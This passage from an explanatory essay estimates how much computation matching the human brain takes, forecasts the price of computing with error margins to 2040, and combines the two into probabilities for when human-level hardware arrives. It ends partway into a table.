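Neurons also need computation to determine when to fire, and estimates of how much depend far more on the choice of model than on any measurement. The table gives Carlsmith's estimates for five models. The first two are simplifications. The third, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, is a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. The fourth is a network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The fifth is the simulation itself, and Carlsmith's figure for it is little more than a guess.

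| Model of a neuron's firing | Operations per neuron per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One simple function, computed every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev's seven-layer network | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation | perhaps 10¹³ | perhaps 10²⁴ |

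Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations already include more detail than a brain's abilities depend on, and he suspects most computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree. He therefore uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for firing decisions as well.

Beniaguev's result is Carlsmith's main evidence for a much higher number. The team needed the large network only because of NMDA receptors. When they removed the receptors' effects from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer could predict the neuron. Carlsmith doubts that the main result settles much, because a smaller network might be enough, the team demanded very precise predictions, and nobody had yet repeated the work. Predicting a neuron may also take more computing than the neuron itself does, just as it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane.

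Learning requires additional computation, because synapses change with experience. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted favoured a learning method that takes about twice as much computation as running the network without learning. Energy use is very roughly consistent with this. More than half of the energy in the neocortex goes to ordinary signalling, so if energy use is proportional to computation, learning can at most double the total. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, including slow-acting chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little, mainly because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He treats 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as a plausible range for the whole brain, but does not state how likely it is to contain the true value.

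### Scaling up from one part

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power required to cover the whole brain. Forecasters can use it without knowing what happens inside neurons. Moravec used the retina, which he thought a computer doing 10⁹ calculations per second could replace. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), puts the brain at between 1,000 and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore becomes anywhere from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

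Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, adapts to changing light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use around 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling these up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This range does not overlap with the one based on Moravec's assumption, which ends at 10¹⁵.

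Another estimate compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network. The network uses about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten images a second that a person can recognise. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling gives only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is probably too low, because the visual cortex also takes part in prediction, learning and movement, and people still recognise images in ways that the network can't match. Carlsmith treats this comparison as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

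### Energy and communication

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, a result known as Landauer's principle. In a calculation that Carlsmith cites, Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and concluded that the brain performs at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. (The usual formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, which puts the limit nearer 7 × 10²¹, but a factor of two matters little here.)

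This limit applies to the brain, but a forecaster needs a limit for the computer that replaces it. A physical process might use very little energy and still take a computer many operations to imitate. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight for FLOP/s, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. Some of the physicists and other experts he spoke to were quite confident that it does not.

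The communication method measures the brain's computing by the traffic between neurons. AI Impacts counts each spike through a synapse as one traversed edge and multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The calculation assumes that the average firing rate is the same for synapses as for neurons. If the neurons that fire fastest also have the most synapses, the brain's figure is higher than this estimate. The benchmark's networks have up to 2 × 10¹² nodes with about 32 links each, whereas the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand links each. AI Impacts expects such differences to matter little, because the time a search takes depends mostly on the total number of links.

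AI Impacts presents the TEPS figure as a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's arithmetic. It is independent of Moravec's retina-based estimate, but like Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, it starts from the number of spikes through synapses. A shared error in the firing rate would therefore bias the TEPS figure and Carlsmith's estimate in the same direction.

The two estimates differ in how many operations they count per spike. AI Impacts' conversion, which uses the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s it found in existing computers, counts about 600, while Carlsmith counts 1 to 100. This is why AI Impacts' converted range, about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is higher than most of Carlsmith's. But the 600 reflects how engineers balance TEPS and FLOP/s in supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same balance in a brain. Carlsmith did not vet this method and gives it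 little weight.

### Enough computing and necessary computing

Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

It is easy to confuse a computing speed that is enough to do what the brain does with one that is required. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, a working model of the brain's signals would show that a certain speed is enough, but cleverer software might need less. Showing that a speed is required is much harder, because one has to rule out every design that would work at a lower speed.

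In symbols, let *M* be the lowest speed that would do the job. Carlsmith's credences are then two points on one cumulative distribution:

> P(*M* ≤ 10¹⁵) > 50%
>
> P(*M* > 10²¹) < 10%

He also gives a median of around 10¹⁵ for a different quantity, *B*, the speed needed to run one specific type of brain model. Since a working model is enough by definition, *M* can't be larger than *B* and may be much smaller. A forecaster who labels a distribution for *B* "computing required for human-level performance" makes the requirement look higher than the evidence supports.

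Human-level hardware is defined as hardware that does "as much computation as a brain", which doesn't quite match either quantity. Carlsmith argues that this phrase has no single meaning. If the old bridge is made of steel, it has no equivalent number of bricks until someone specifies what the bricks have to do. A forecaster should therefore say which quantity the brain figure stands for. *M* fits best for forecasting when affordable machines could do human work.

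### One distribution from several models

The average firing rate is a parameter with a true value, and better recordings should bring estimates closer to it. But researchers can't determine from the firing rate whether two equations or a seven-layer network is the better model of a neuron.

Uncertainty about parameters is fairly easy to handle on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. Suppose that Carlsmith's ranges for the number of synapses, the firing rate and the operations per spike are 90% intervals for independent quantities that follow bell curves on that scale. The ranges are one, one and two orders of magnitude wide, so the 90% interval for the product is √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4, orders of magnitude wide. It runs from about 6 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together gives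 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which is too wide for a 90% interval because all three inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end.

That calculation holds only if the model is right. When several models might be right, the forecaster can give each a weight equal to the credence that it is the correct one, and average the distributions:

> P(*M* ≤ *x*) = *w*₁P₁(*M* ≤ *x*) + *w*₂P₂(*M* ≤ *x*) + *w*₃P₃(*M* ≤ *x*)

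The weights add up to 1, and P₁ is the distribution a forecaster would hold if certain that the first model was correct. The result is called a mixture.

As an illustration, a forecaster might give 65% weight to the spike calculation, with a median of 10¹⁵ and a standard deviation of 0.75 orders of magnitude. Another 20% could go to the view that modelling individual neurons is wasteful because their activity is noisy and redundant, with a median of 10¹³, and the remaining 15% to the view that every neuron needs something like Beniaguev's network, with a median of 10²¹. The last two have standard deviations of one order of magnitude. These weights are invented, but the mixture agrees with both of Carlsmith's credences, giving a 52% chance that 10¹⁵ is enough and a 7.5% chance that more than 10²¹ is required.

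The table compares the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

| FLOP/s required | Mixture | Single bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 10% | 17% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 75% | 55% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | 0.6% | 19% |
| 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ | 7% | 7% |
| Above 10²¹ | 7.5% | 2% |

The bell curve puts 19% of its probability between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹, a region that none of the three models supports, and most of that 19% is taken from the region containing the leading model's estimate. It also gives the worst case about a quarter of the probability it should have, and gives only a 42% chance that 10¹⁵ is enough, which contradicts Carlsmith. A wider curve would put more probability in the upper tail, but also more below 10¹³.

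A mixture also helps identify which measurements would narrow the estimate most. Here, almost nine tenths of the variance comes from differences between the models, so even a perfect measurement of the firing rate would barely narrow the result. An experiment that tests the models could narrow it much more. Beniaguev's team proposed training a single biological neuron to classify handwritten digits, as their network could. Suppose the neuron has a 30% chance of failing if the network model is right and a 99% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a failure would cut that model's weight from 15% to about 5%, and the chance of needing more than 10²¹ would fall from 7.5% to about 2.5%. There is no obvious way to make this update with a single bell curve.

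The weights should not depend on how many people have published each kind of estimate. Carlsmith lists nine authors, from Ralph Merkle in 1989 to Max Tegmark in 2017, who multiplied synapses by firing rates and got results between about 10¹² and 10¹⁷. Their estimates differ mostly in the inputs. If the approach is wrong, all nine estimates are wrong, so a forecaster who gives each estimate its own weight counts the same model nine times.

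### The choice of experts

The weights have to be elicited from people, and they depend on who is asked. Carlsmith spoke to people who had relevant expertise and were willing to talk, without trying to find a representative sample. Some had been recommended by other interviewees or had professional ties to his circle. He says that this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. A neuroscientist who thinks the brain is far too complicated for such estimates has little reason to discuss them, and is unlikely to recommend a colleague who would.

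Carlsmith also relies on what he takes to be the majority view among experts, not counting those who remain agnostic. Some of his experts start from simple models and want evidence before adding detail, while others start from the brain's full complexity and want evidence before leaving anything out. Since there is little evidence either way, people can keep whichever starting point they were trained in. Several admitted that gut feeling, or a wish for their own research to matter, may influence their views.

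A small correction for this bias would change the conclusion. Moving ten percentage points of the illustrative mixture from the spike calculation to the seven-layer network lowers the chance that 10¹⁵ is enough from 52% to 47% and raises the chance that more than 10²¹ is required from 7.5% to 12.5%. Neither figure would then meet Carlsmith's thresholds. It would help if anyone who reuses his credences tested a shift of this size and reported how the forecast changes.

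### Newer estimates and simulations

Five years after Carlsmith, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", again because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. It gives the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's work as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, a range that must exclude the simulation of single molecules.

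The calculations behind the online summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* cover two fairly simple kinds of model. One uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, and the other divides each neuron into five compartments and applies Hodgkin–Huxley equations to each. The summary estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and that a mouse-brain simulation needs 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

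The human figure is 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but most of the gap probably arises because the simulation updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that means 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates a second, before counting the operations in each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing only when spikes arrive would cut the total by a few orders of magnitude, to around Carlsmith's upper figures. The saving could be smaller in dense, highly active networks, where tracking the spikes also takes computation.

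The computing needed could also exceed the new figures. Both models omit the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and neither can form new long-term memories. More detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale brain model on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. This shows that people can build a machine large enough to run that model, but it is little evidence of whether the model can do what a brain does. A simulation can have 86 billion simplified neurons and still be unable to recognise a face. Forecasters therefore have no reason to put more weight on estimates that assume simple neurons, and the range of estimates is about as wide as it was in 2020.

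Evidence that could change the weights is more likely to come from small animals, where researchers can compare a model with the whole creature. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith found no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025 models had reproduced some of the worm's behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain had correctly predicted how certain circuits work in feeding and grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies to find out which details a model can omit. If a simulated fly with simple model neurons behaved like a real one, including in situations its designers had not prepared it for, a forecaster would have good reason to move weight away from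 the seven-layer network.

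## Forecasting the price of computing with error margins

People know far more about the price of computing than about the brain, because manufacturers publish their chips' speeds and price records go back decades. Yet AI Impacts' range for 2017, 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar, spans a factor of 100. Estimates of the trend also differ widely. The research group Epoch AI collected earlier estimates for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. In one from 2018, 32-bit price-performance rose tenfold in 5 years, while in one from 2019 the same rise took nearly 15. Epoch found errors in the faster estimate, but much of the disagreement in this field comes from people measuring different things.

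### What counts as the price and the speed

The 2017 range comes from AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), which the group kept updating. For GPUs, it used the recommended retail price of the chip alone. A buyer also needs the rest of the computer. In 2015, AI Impacts found a complete server selling for about 36% more than the four processors inside it. Electricity added roughly another 10% over three years.

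In 2017 AI Impacts calculated that renting Amazon's cloud computers cost two to three orders of magnitude more per FLOP/s than buying GPUs. The gap is much smaller for AI chips today. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, or about $1 an hour over three years of continuous use, while Latent Space reported rents of about $2 an hour. The rent also covers the server, the electricity and the cloud company's profit.

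The price also depends on who is buying. Epoch values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB300 gives 2.3 times that of an H100. Part of Google's advantage is that its figure leaves out a profit margin like Nvidia's.

Speeds vary even more than prices. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has a peak speed of 2.82 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 64 bits. According to *Highlights* (2026), from the TOP500 supercomputer ranking, it reaches 1.81 × 10¹⁸ on the standard test, which solves a large set of equations. On a second test, which depends much more on moving data, it reaches 0.017 × 10¹⁸, or 0.6% of its peak. On a third, which allows lower precision, it reaches 16.7 × 10¹⁸. The fastest and slowest results for this machine differ by a factor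 of nearly 1,000.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts prices with the US consumer price index, chosen after some debate because it shows what else the money could have bought. Another Epoch comparison uses a producer price index for the data industry and prices each GPU at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server.

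### The trend up to 2022

AI Impacts' long-run figure, a tenfold fall in the price of computing every four years, covers about 25 years. Over 75 years, the price fell tenfold every eight years on average. One source for the four-year figure is a Wikipedia price list in which the cost of a billion FLOP/s falls by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the last price on that list, for 2015, and could not. That price was less than a tenth of the lowest the group could find on sale.

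An error of one order of magnitude hardly affects a 54-year trend, since progress of 13 orders of magnitude instead of 14 changes the pace from one order of magnitude every 3.9 years to one every 4.2 years. But the same error could hide most of the progress in a single decade. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* explains that half an order of magnitude of recent progress can disappear in data this noisy.

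For the recent trend, AI Impacts therefore used two more consistent sets of GPU data. Peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices gave an estimate of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement, while scores from Passmark, a benchmark that users run on their own machines, gave 12 years. AI Impacts warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining mistakes probably favoured believable results.

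Epoch later analysed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or rose tenfold in about eight years. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was longer, at 2.95 years. Epoch's next estimate, in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), implies a tenfold gain in just under nine years.

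### The position in 2026

Epoch's latest series covers the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025. Their performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) repeats that rate. It implies a tenfold gain in 5.8 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

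Epoch measures performance here in bit-operations, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. To get FLOP/s at a particular precision, a forecaster has to use the chip's specification. The table does this for the H100 and for the GB300, the chip buyers spent the most on at the end of 2025. The 32-bit and 16-bit speeds are peak figures from Epoch's table of chip speeds, and the 8-bit speeds are twice the 16-bit ones because both chips are designed that way. The GB300's price of about $43,000 is inferred from Epoch's figures of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second and 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar.

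| Precision | H100 at $26,000 (2025) | GB300 at about $43,000 (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar | 1.9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar |
| 16-bit | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

The newer chip provides less 32-bit computing for the money than the older one, and both fall within AI Impacts' range for 2017. This doesn't mean that computing stopped getting cheaper, because the cheapest chips in the 2017 data included gaming cards, which cost far less than data-centre chips, and Nvidia has since designed its AI chips mainly for calculations with shorter numbers.

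A comparison with the P100, Nvidia's 2016 data-centre chip, shows how much the trend depends on numerical precision. Epoch calculates that the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but gives 37 times as many bit-operations per dollar, a gain of about 48% a year. The gain is 24-fold (41% a year) using the chips' 16-bit speeds, but only 1.6-fold (5% a year) using their 32-bit speeds. Applying the 49% trend to 32-bit arithmetic will therefore make a forecast far too optimistic.

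The price of computing is also different from the price of using AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. This decline reflects better algorithms and competition between AI companies as well as cheaper hardware, so a hardware forecast based on it would greatly exaggerate progress.

### Error margins from past prices

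An interval around a fitted trend, such as Epoch's 36% to 66%, describes how precisely past growth is estimated. It doesn't account for later changes in the growth rate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed a method for estimating how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be at each distance into the future.

They treat the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, μ (the drift), plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*:

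> log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

In a random walk, a shock to the price of computing is permanent, and later shocks add to it. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest price, even if it is some way off the old trend line, and projects forward the average yearly change from the last *m* years. A forecaster using a fixed trend line would instead expect the price to return to the line after a bad year.

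This forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over *t* years the new shocks add up, and their variances total *K*²*t*. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Being wrong about the drift by a little each year produces an error *t* times as large after *t* years, and squaring that gives *K*²*t*²/*m*. Together:

> Variance of the forecast error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

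With 15 past changes, the bracketed term equals 6.7 for a forecast 5 years ahead and 30 for one 15 years ahead. Shocks cause most of the error until the forecast horizon exceeds the length of the past record, after which uncertainty about the drift causes more.

The forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same short record, which makes large errors more likely than under a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond therefore use a Student *t* distribution, which has fatter tails, with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. This multiplies the average squared error by a further (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which has no finite answer with three or fewer yearly changes. Epoch's latest series is too short for this method because it has only two yearly changes, improvements of 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025.

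Shocks also tend to persist, since a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter, θ, that carries part of each year's shock into the next:

> Variance = *K*² × [(1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²)(*t* + *t*²/*m*) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula back.

### How well the method worked

Farmer and Lafond tested the formulas on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They went back to each year in the record, estimated the drift and the shocks from the latest six years of costs available at that point, and forecast costs for every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

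The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formulas predict, but the version without persistent shocks predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 fitted the errors well at nearly every horizon.

The test is not fully independent, because the researchers chose 0.63 to match the same errors they were testing against. Averaging the values estimated for individual technologies gave 0.25, which was inconsistent with the forecast errors. Still, adjusting a single number was enough to match the errors at 20 different horizons, and it could easily have turned out that no value did.

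Two other results matter for a forecast to 2040. Using more past data reduced the errors, at least up to 16 years of data, which is a reason to use a long record rather than a short one. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, but there was some evidence of it beyond that.

### A forecast to 2040

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the 16-bit price-performance of AI chips at the end of 2040. The starting point is the GB300's 5.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2025, so *t* is 15. The forecaster estimates the drift from Epoch's data on 470 GPUs, whose price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. Log cost therefore fell by 0.28 a year, and *m* is 15 for this record. Most of the data are for 32-bit speeds, but Epoch found a similar rate for the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures.

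The size of the yearly shocks is harder to find because Epoch published only a trend, not a year-by-year series. It can be estimated from Farmer and Lafond's data instead. In their data, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and a straight line fitted to the points gives *K* = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost). For GPUs, this is about 0.23.

The median forecast is a 68-fold improvement, to 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per dollar. With θ at 0.63, the standard deviation is 0.23 × √54.4, or 1.7 in natural logarithms (0.74 orders of magnitude). Under a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from 2.4 × 10¹¹ to 6.5 × 10¹³, a factor of 16 either side of the median. The factor would be 20 under a Student distribution, and 8 under a normal distribution without persistent shocks.

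This interval covers most of the disagreement about the trend. By 2040, AI Impacts' slowest rate, tenfold in 16 years, gives a 9-fold improvement, and Epoch's rate of 49% a year gives a 400-fold improvement. Extending Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate would produce a narrower range of 100-fold to 2,000-fold, which excludes the median forecast from the longer record.

### What the record leaves out

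Farmer and Lafond did not model structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend, but their data contain several, and the resulting forecast errors helped determine θ. A forecaster who widens the interval for every imaginable break would therefore count the ordinary ones twice. Any extra widening should cover only what the data behind the forecast could not have shown.

Transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, and electricity may limit the fall in computing costs before the shrinking stops. Farmer and Lafond point out that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal power, so cheaper power stations can reduce the total only so far. AI Impacts estimated that three years of electricity for two systems cost 13% as much as their hardware. At that ratio, if chips became 68 times cheaper but used the same energy per operation, the full cost of computing would fall only about eightfold.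 A forecast based on purchase prices should therefore come with a separate forecast of energy efficiency.

H100 rents fell by about three quarters after the rush for the chip ended, while Epoch's figure for the purchase price fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 between 2023 and 2025. Shortages end, but a random walk makes every price change permanent. For rental prices, it therefore makes more sense to add a fixed amount to the variance than one that grows each year. If a shortage or glut typically moves rents by a factor of two, this addition raises the standard deviation of the forecast for 2040 only from 0.74 to 0.80 orders of magnitude, but triples the standard deviation of a forecast one year ahead.

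Strong competition could force Nvidia to cut its margins and charge much less for the same chip. The gap between Google's TPU and the GB300, a factor of about 2.5, gives a rough idea of how far prices could fall. This kind of drop can happen only once, so it doesn't belong in the yearly trend.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits built for AI calculations, made chips about ten times faster. The 32-bit trend for the 470 GPUs does not include that jump. Another jump from a new chip design is possible, but gains from using even shorter numbers can't be included in a forecast of 16-bit speed.

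A forecaster can combine such possibilities in a mixture, as with the models of the brain, and try to base each weight on a past frequency. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, or 20%, because their costs had not fallen significantly. Someone forecasting in the past could not have known which technologies to drop, so the error formula leaves out the risk that costs will not fall significantly. The forecaster might therefore give a 20% weight to a scenario in which prices follow the trend until 2030 and then stop falling. That is probably too pessimistic for chips, given their long record of improvement, but other people can see where the number came from and dispute it.

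The weight for a new design is harder to set. One tenfold jump in roughly 15 years would suggest about even odds of another by 2040. But much of that jump came from using lower-precision numbers, so 20% seems more reasonable for a jump at a fixed precision. The remaining 60% goes to the original forecast.

| Improvement from 2025 to 2040 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
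| Farmer and Lafond's method | 4-fold | 68-fold | 1,100-fold |
| The same, with a possible stall and a possible jump | 2-fold | 62-fold | 2,800-fold |
| Epoch's 2023–2025 trend, extended | 100-fold | 400-fold | 2,000-fold |

The two extra scenarios hardly change the median, but they move each end of the interval out by a factor of two or more. If the forecaster halves the weight of the stall and adds the difference to the weight of the original forecast, the lower end rises and the upper end barely moves, so anyone who disagrees with a weight can see what it affects.

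There are also reasons to doubt the central trend. A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that doubling times of two to three years are poor guides to the future because these short-run estimates miss a consistent trend in the record from 1900 to 2023. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that also found accelerating progress in computers over long periods, but suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation for 50 years or less. A forecast to 2040 is within that limit, although the slowdown AI Impacts measured before 2017 shows that the pace can also drop for a decade.

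Forecasters can also check the trend with Wright's law, which predicts costs from how many units manufacturers have produced. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and colleagues found that these forecasts usually miss in the same direction as forecasts based on time, and by a similar amount. If the two methods agree about 2040, their agreement is therefore little reason to narrow the interval.

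## Combining the estimates into a distribution over dates

With a brain estimate, a current price and a price trend, a forecaster can calculate a date. AI Impacts used one formula:

> *T* = log(*H* / *C*) / log(*R*)

*T* is the number of years from December 2017 until human-level hardware arrives, and a negative *T* means the hardware had already arrived. *H* is the price-performance at which a machine matches a brain at human cost, *C* is the price-performance that buyers could get in 2017, and *R* is the factor by which price-performance grows each year. If *H* were 100 times *C* and price-performance rose tenfold every eight years, *T* would be 16.

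*H* depends on the human wage. A human paid $100 an hour costs $2.6 million over three years of continuous work (about 26,000 hours). AI Impacts divided its brain estimate, 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, by that amount to get an *H* of 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. For *C*, it used 0.3 to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. Its range for *R*, 1.16 to 1.78, corresponds to a tenfold gain every 16 years at the slow end and every four years at the fast end.

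### Combining the endpoints

The quickest way to get a range for *T* is to put the most extreme values into the formula. The earliest date combines the lowest *H* with the highest *C*, and the latest date does the reverse:

> Earliest: log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / (30 × 10⁹)) / log(1.16) = −14 years
>
> Latest: log(13 × 10¹⁰ / (0.3 × 10⁹)) / log(1.16) = 41 years

Human-level hardware therefore arrived as early as 2003 or will arrive as late as 2058.

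Both lines use the slow growth rate, which produces the widest range because it moves the crossing further from 2017 in either direction. With *R* at 1.78, the 41 years become about 10.5 and the −14 becomes −3.5, which gives a range from mid-2014 to mid-2028. A reader who sees only "−14 to 41 years" can't tell that the late date depends on prices continuing to fall at the slowest rate that AI Impacts considered. The early date is also rather artificial, because it assumes that prices fell at this slow rate before 2017 too, although forecasters can look up what computers cost in those years.

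### Drawing from whole distributions

AI Impacts warned that the width of the endpoint range doesn't necessarily mean much. The 41-year endpoint combines the highest brain estimate, the lowest current price-performance and the slowest growth. If the three ranges were independent 90% intervals, each of these values would have a 5% chance of being reached or passed, and the chance of this happening for all three would be 1 in 8,000.

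A Monte Carlo calculation gives such combinations an appropriately small weight. The forecaster chooses a distribution for each input, and a computer draws a random value from each distribution and calculates *T*. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the forecaster sorts the results. The share below zero is the chance that human-level hardware has already arrived, and the middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval.

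This calculation assumes that *H*, *C* and the yearly gain in orders of magnitude, log₁₀ *R*, are independent and lognormal, and that the published ranges are 90% intervals. The medians are then 2.3 × 10¹⁰ for *H*, 3 × 10⁹ for *C* and a tenfold gain about every eight years. The median arrival is about seven years after the forecast, in late 2024, and the 90% interval for *T* runs from about −3 to 22 years. The endpoint range of −14 to 41 years is more than twice as wide and would contain the true date about 99.5% of the time.

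Independence is a strong assumption because *C* and *R* both come from price records. If hardware in 2017 was worse value than people thought, prices had probably been falling more slowly than they thought too. If *C* and *R* are perfectly correlated, the chance of a wait longer than 22 years rises from 5% to 11%. The chance that the hardware has already arrived doesn't change, because it depends only on whether *H* is below *C*.

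### From the calculation to 30%, 45% and 25%

AI Impacts also ran a calculation with whole distributions that it considered more realistic. The result was −14 to 22 years with the brain estimates above, and −31 to 99 years (1986 to 2116) with a very wide set of brain estimates. The calculated chance that human-level hardware had already arrived was around 20% to 40%. For its published forecast, the group gave the narrower brain estimates 60% of the weight and the wide ones 40%.

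Neither result has a stated coverage level, but we can guess it from the published numbers. If both are 90% intervals of bell curves over years, the weighted average comes within three percentage points of the forecast.

| Calculation | Already past in 2017 | Within the next 22 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow brain estimates | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Wide brain estimates | 19% | 19% | 62% |
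| 60/40 weighted average | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Published forecast | 30% | 45% | 25% |

In this reconstruction, the wide brain estimates account for 25 of the 28 percentage points of probability on arrival after 2040. The narrow estimates alone would give human-level hardware a 95% chance of arriving by 2040, and the wide ones alone would give it 38%. The published 75% is a compromise between these two very different opinions about the brain, and the choice to weight them 60/40 in favor of the narrow estimates matters as much as anything in the formula. Reversing the weights would lower the reconstructed chance of arrival by 2040 from 72% to 61%.

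### Why the ranges need a coverage level

The inputs have no coverage level either. For the chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, the effect is easy to work out by hand, because *R* drops out. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the range for *H* has its midpoint at 10.36 and extends 0.76 either side, and the range for *C* has its midpoint at 9.48 and extends 1.00 either side. If both are lognormal and independent:

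> Gap between the midpoints: 10.36 − 9.48 = 0.88
>
> Combined half-width: √(0.76² + 1.00²) = 1.25

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of its midpoint, so on that reading the standard deviation of the gap is 1.25 / 1.645 = 0.76. Human-level hardware has already arrived if the true gap is below zero. Zero is 0.88 / 0.76 = 1.16 standard deviations below the midpoint, so the chance of that is about 12%. The divisor 1.645 becomes 1.28 for an 80% interval and 0.67 for a 50% interval.

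The table adds the other two parts of the forecast, with the range for *R* read at the same coverage level.

| If the ranges are | Already past in 2017 | Within the next 22 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
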